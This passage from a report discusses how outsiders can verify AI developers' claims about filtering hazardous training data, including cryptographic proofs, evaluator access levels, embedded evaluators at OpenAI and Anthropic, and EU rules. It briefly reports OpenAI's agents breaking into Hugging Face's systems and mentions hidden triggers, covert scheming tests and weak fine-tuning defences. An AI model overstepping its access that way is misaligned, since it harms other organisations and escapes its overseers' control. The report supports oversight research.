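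*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses undeclared data with a system that records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data in a signed chain at every training step. The system replays a random sample of the steps, 1% in the main tests, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. With this system, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

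If a developer slips undeclared text into k training steps and the system replays each step with probability 1%, it replays at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is about 95% for 300 steps but only about 5% for five. Such spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who secretly trains on a whole subject, but they can easily miss a handful of pages.

It also has limits as a check on claims that training data was filtered. To confirm that a particular text was not used, the verifier needs access to the training data as well as the model. The fingerprints can show that a given passage is absent, but the same fact may appear in other words, so someone still has to search the data by meaning. The practical version of the system also relies on a disguised program on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter the program.

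Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust. They are cryptographic proofs that let anyone check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request computations on the committed data. This would solve the problem that OpenMined raised, because the developer could not swap in a cleaned copy of the dataset for the search.

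The obstacle is the computing time a proof takes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single LoRA fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving one of the five-day Deep Ignorance runs would take nearly 14 years on the same hardware.

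Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, also consider that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. In their method, the developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. An evaluator could use this method to make sure that every test result comes from the same model, but it provides no evidence about the training data.

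### Deriving what the filter removed

Proof that a developer removed every hazardous document would not show that the model is unable to help with the hazardous task. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain why in *UnUnlearning* with an example about animals. Suppose a model must not know about tigers. It knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big, is striped and gallops. A user who describes a big, striped cat has given the model enough to reason about tigers, though it has never read about one. The developer could prevent this by removing the idea of stripes, but then the model would be worse at answering questions about zebras.

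In this example the user supplies the missing definition, much as the open-book test supplies the missing fact. A capable model might also combine what it knows without such help. Shumailov and colleagues argue that no form of unlearning can solve the problem, because unlearning can at best match a model that never saw the forbidden material. They conclude that developers also need to screen prompts and answers, though they expect such screening to be imperfect.

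*UnUnlearning* offers an argument but no experiments, and the argument applies to some kinds of knowledge more than others. A model can't work out the year the WHO was founded by reasoning, and much of laboratory science similarly consists of results that somebody had to measure. A procedure that follows from general chemistry or biology is easier to reconstruct. The filtered Deep Ignorance models evidently derived few of the missing facts, but they were small and had little ability to reason. An evaluator would have to test whether a stronger model can work out the hazardous steps from the ordinary science that the filter left in, even if the developer had documented the filter well.

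## What access do outside evaluators get, and what has been proposed?

Most of the tests described so far need more access than customers of a commercial model get, so outsiders can run them only if the developer agrees. Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports and found that, up to January 2026, developers often limited evaluators to querying a model and sometimes let them read its chain of thought. Developers gave evaluators little technical information, much of it impossible to verify, and days rather than weeks to do their work. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised much deeper access, and OpenAI has begun a first round of providing it.

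### What evaluators had received by January 2026

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. That is long enough to ask a set of questions and try some jailbreaks, but hardly long enough for a careful relearning test. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on biology papers took about 17 hours, on a model with only 6.9 billion weights. At that rate, testing six learning rates three times each would take nearly 13 days if the runs were done one after another. Retraining on a few hundred known facts is much quicker, so it is the better choice when time is short.

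Government evaluators had received more help with safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) several versions of the classifiers that screen a model's traffic. The companies also shared details such as the safeguards' architecture, known weaknesses, content policies and classifier scores. With this access, an evaluator can tell when a classifier blocked an answer, but still can't tell what knowledge the model's weights contain.

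Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator that had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model. They count fine-tuning on custom data as something developers had already offered, but OpenAI had offered it as a commercial product, through the kind of service it is now closing. Their account rests on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further, which is a good reason for evaluators to report what access they were given. Casper and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on black-box audits that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

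### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and promised evaluators the same access as an employee, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no uniform set of rules.

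OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Depending on the task, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and internal documents, according to the statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The consultancy Accenture is to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says it is also giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

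| Evaluator and host | Subject | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for a team of six over four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records |
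| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers, for six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of model internals |
| METR and Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic's safety practices | Access comparable to an employee's |

Goodfire's project comes closest to giving an outsider weight access to a closed model. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, and it plans to put researchers inside OpenAI. Its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work. The announcements describe plans rather than results, and it is unclear whether Goodfire may change the weights or only read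 activations.

An evaluator can have access to a model's checkpoints without having access to their weights. METR's terms at OpenAI refer to sampling from checkpoints, which means sending them queries. With such queries, METR could find out when a model acquired or lost a fact, but not whether the model still held a fact it had stopped stating.

OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the OpenAI projects examines whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge. An evaluator checking a data filter would need much the same access as Apollo, especially to the training data and the people who prepared it, but would have a different assignment.

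Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of an employee's access. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these limits appear in Apollo's own announcement.

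The publication rules would strongly affect what an evaluator could report about a filtering claim. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator working under these terms that the filter had been off for part of a training run. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the evaluator couldn't establish it from the logs, the evaluator could report that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

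Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, CNBC reports.

Anthropic's financial ties to Accenture raise a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited company hires it and "third-party" if the company does not. By that definition, Accenture is an external auditor. Anthropic has also discussed evaluations with several nonprofits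 that would use their own funds, which would make them closer to third-party auditors.

### What the EU rules and AEF-1 require

The European Union has the most developed rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign its Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice (what developers generally accept), the state of the art (the forefront of research and governance) or something more innovative. Following best practice is not necessarily enough to comply.

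On time, the Code is more definite. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 received. It also has provisions that bear directly on missing knowledge:

- For monitoring after release, evaluators must be able to use the versions with the fewest safeguards and read their chains of thought.
- Evaluation teams must receive training data, test sets and earlier results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method.
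- Evaluators must assess whether safeguards work and how easily someone could get round them.

No test of the finished model can establish whether a developer filtered its data, so an evaluator asked to confirm the filtering has a good case for seeing some of that data. But under the Code, a developer could argue that a summary is sufficient.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission powers that do not depend on the Code. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers that refuse access. The article mentions source code but not weights, though "other technical means" could plausibly cover fine-tuning or an interface for reading activations.

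AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Testing a claim that the weights lack certain knowledge should require at least fine-tuning access, since an unlearned model and a filtered one can give the same answers. The Forum recommends fine-tuning access where customers can fine-tune the model. That covers misuse by customers but is too narrow for stolen weights, because a thief can fine-tune a model even when customers can't.

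### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels (AL1, AL2 and AL3) to make "appropriate" more concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time, and includes everything in the level below. They match the levels to the Code's best practice, state of the art and more innovative standards.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
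|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Topics the developer excluded or kept, system prompt, safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, token log-probabilities, control over sampling and classifier responses | Adds detailed test methods, sampling settings and tool configurations | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
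| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with any loss and full access to the classifiers | Adds the make-up of the datasets, how the developer prepared them and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where the results decide whether to deploy |

Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2 now. Even AL1 is more than some evaluators have had, since it includes a helpful-only version of the model and four weeks of access.

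The three kinds of access can partly make up for one another. For example, token probabilities let an evaluator get a precise result with fewer samples, which saves time. But detailed information is of little use without time to read it. Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind can fully replace another. They give the example of a hidden trigger, which is very hard to find with queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

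### Which claims each level can test

An evaluator with AL1 can test the behaviour claim thoroughly, and can test the other two claims further than the label "black-box" implies. The checkpoints are the most useful part of this access because the evaluator can use a copy saved at the end of pretraining to show that a filter did not work, if the developer supplies the right copy. The evaluator can also give the open-book test to a helpful-only version of the model and use the list of excluded topics to choose questions.

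AL2 adds token probabilities and unfiltered fine-tuning. The fine-tuning matters more for the content claim, because evaluators need it to retrain the model on known hazardous facts. AL3 allows attacks on the activations and training with a custom loss. It could also help expose tricks such as the rescaled weights of Rosati and colleagues, if the evaluator can see the weights' scale.

The levels fit the history claim less well. Charnock and colleagues divide information about training data into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. Substantial disclosure includes the proportion of dual-use text (text with both harmless and harmful uses) and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. But AL2 asks for no more information about training data than AL1 does, because no leading company appears to have disclosed more. AL2 therefore omits the figure most relevant to a filtering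 claim, and the description of AL3 doesn't list it separately.

Such an estimate would be valuable even though it comes from the developer, but a small percentage can be misleading. Suppose the developer of a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* reported that only 0.06% of its training text was dual-use material its filter had missed. That would be about as much text as the 305 million tokens of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models. The missed text might be much less relevant than those papers, so the developer would need to report the amount in tokens, define dual-use and give the filter's miss rate on labelled documents.

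Charnock and colleagues say that companies can choose a different level for each kind of access. For a filtering claim, it would be sensible to combine AL2 access to the model with AL3 information about the training data. The company could then keep its activations and gradients private. Letting an evaluator query the dataset under controlled conditions would count as comprehensive disclosure.

### Objections to deeper access, and the replies

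Developers worry most that someone will steal the weights, but an evaluator can do almost everything without a copy of them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators work on it through an interface. Evaluators can run whatever processes they like, including computing gradients, altering activations and fine-tuning the model, but they cannot copy its weights.

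This arrangement is practical because the test results are much smaller than the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. Retraining on known facts produces a few hundred right or wrong answers, and even a full set of loss curves would fit in a few megabytes. A developer could therefore set a tight limit on what leaves the server without hindering the test. Some risk remains, as Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of a model. Tests that export only scores reveal much less than tests that export activations.

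The same interface protects some trade secrets, but token probabilities still reveal others, and detailed information about training data could show competitors how a company prepares it. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that close automatically, access to only the files each person needs, and logs of what people open. For the most sensitive documents, companies in other industries use supervised reading rooms on their own premises. OpenAI's assessors will also work in a secure environment on site.

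Cen and Alur argue that auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline, because a procedure that works for many companies can't be tailored to every system. This is a good argument against requiring each evaluator to study a model's internals in detail. It is a weaker argument against retraining on known facts, which works the same way on almost any language model and requires only fine-tuning access. Companies have also used the case against deep access to their advantage. Casper and colleagues note that Google, when lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code.

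The evaluator's own test files could also leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with dangerous training files would be a more attractive target. It would be safer to keep those files, and any model trained on them, on the developer's secure servers and to delete them after the test.

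An evaluator might still be unwilling to show its questions to a developer, and the developer might be unwilling to share its model. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs an agreed program while hiding the data from the machine's owner. It could let the evaluator test the model while keeping both the questions and the model secret. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

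Giving outside evaluators access also takes staff time and causes delay. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often shortly before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison officer and common standards, so that companies don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch. They concede that a model may change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators test the wrong version.

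Delay is less of a problem for claims that a model lacks knowledge than for most other claims. A developer filters its pretraining data before pretraining begins, so evaluators can examine the filter and the pretrained model during post-training. Shortly before release, they need only check the text the developer added later and repeat a few quick tests on the final version.

### Tests the developer runs and outsiders review

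A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by running the tests itself and asking outsiders to review them. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI ran such tests and had outside experts review the method. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, they were at best slightly ahead of other open models.

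Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer reported such fine-tuning tests before release. The tests are good evidence of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what knowledge its weights held, because both browsing and the training tasks could supply missing knowledge. To judge whether the weights lacked hazardous knowledge, OpenAI would have needed a test on facts that neither browsing nor the training tasks provided, and a reference model trained on filtered data.

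By reading a plan, reviewers can catch faults such as a missing control, questions that allow shortcuts, a developer trying too few learning rates, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. With the logs and the code, they can also check the calculations.

It is much harder for outsiders to know whether the developer left out a run with an awkward result, tested the version it later released, or tried as hard as a real attacker would. The last is a serious concern because papers that propose defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack those defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Examples and steps are different units, but the gap suggests that people who test their own safeguards tend to stop too early.

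Reviewers who want to check a company's report still rely largely on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, the company's non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Charnock and colleagues report that, in another case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company that makes a false statement of this kind risks its reputation, but the reviewer cannot independently check the statement.

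Access to more documents is not enough if there are too many to read. Three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They spent six days on site over three visits, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers said this analysis often lacked key details or was wrong. A pretraining dataset is far too large to read, so reviewers of a data filter would have to rely on samples and searches.

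Reviewers could learn more from a developer-run test by controlling part of it. They could choose the facts for the held-out set only after the developer has finalized the model. They could also have the developer run the same procedure on a reference model, without telling the developer which result should be positive. Finally, they could pick some runs for the developer to repeat in front of them, although a few repeats give limited assurance. For example, if a developer had misreported 3 of 18 runs, reviewers who picked 4 at random to be repeated would miss all three about 45% of the time.

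Once a model's weights are released, anyone can repeat the whole test. By then the result cannot prevent the release, and copies may already be widespread. For example, gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, had more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers release open-weight models in stages, for instance by first offering an API for fine-tuning. Outsiders could then run their own relearning tests while the developer could still decide not to release the weights.

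### What developers disclose about their filters

Developers publish little about how they filter training data, even for models whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open language models from 2025 and recorded how much information each contained about selecting training data for safety.

| Length of the description | Models |
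|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma3 (Google) |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG AI Research), Llada-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) |

Six of the ten say something about filtering, but some of their descriptions concern later stages of training, so the count doesn't show that six developers removed hazardous text before pretraining. Casper and colleagues recorded only the length of each description, not the quality of the filtering, and a developer may have filtered its data without saying so. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they note that developers often don't say how much data they removed, which makes it hard to compare filters or explain why some work and others don't.

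Outsiders have checked a filter's effects when the weights were public, as two groups did with the genome model Evo 2. For gpt-oss, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own comparison with o4-mini, which Casper and colleagues interpret as showing that the filtering was ineffective. Outsiders can now test gpt-oss themselves, but they can't determine from the weights what the filter removed.

Outsiders have had neither the weights nor the training data of closed models. Charnock and colleagues say that no leading company had told evaluators more than which topics it excluded or kept. If they are right, nobody outside those companies could have measured by January 2026 what share of hazardous material a filter missed. The pilot in which an evaluator searched a private dataset without reading it used a collection hosted by EleutherAI, not a commercial developer's training data. Apollo's work at OpenAI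 includes access to relevant training data, so it may show whether a company will let outsiders examine such data and publish what they find.
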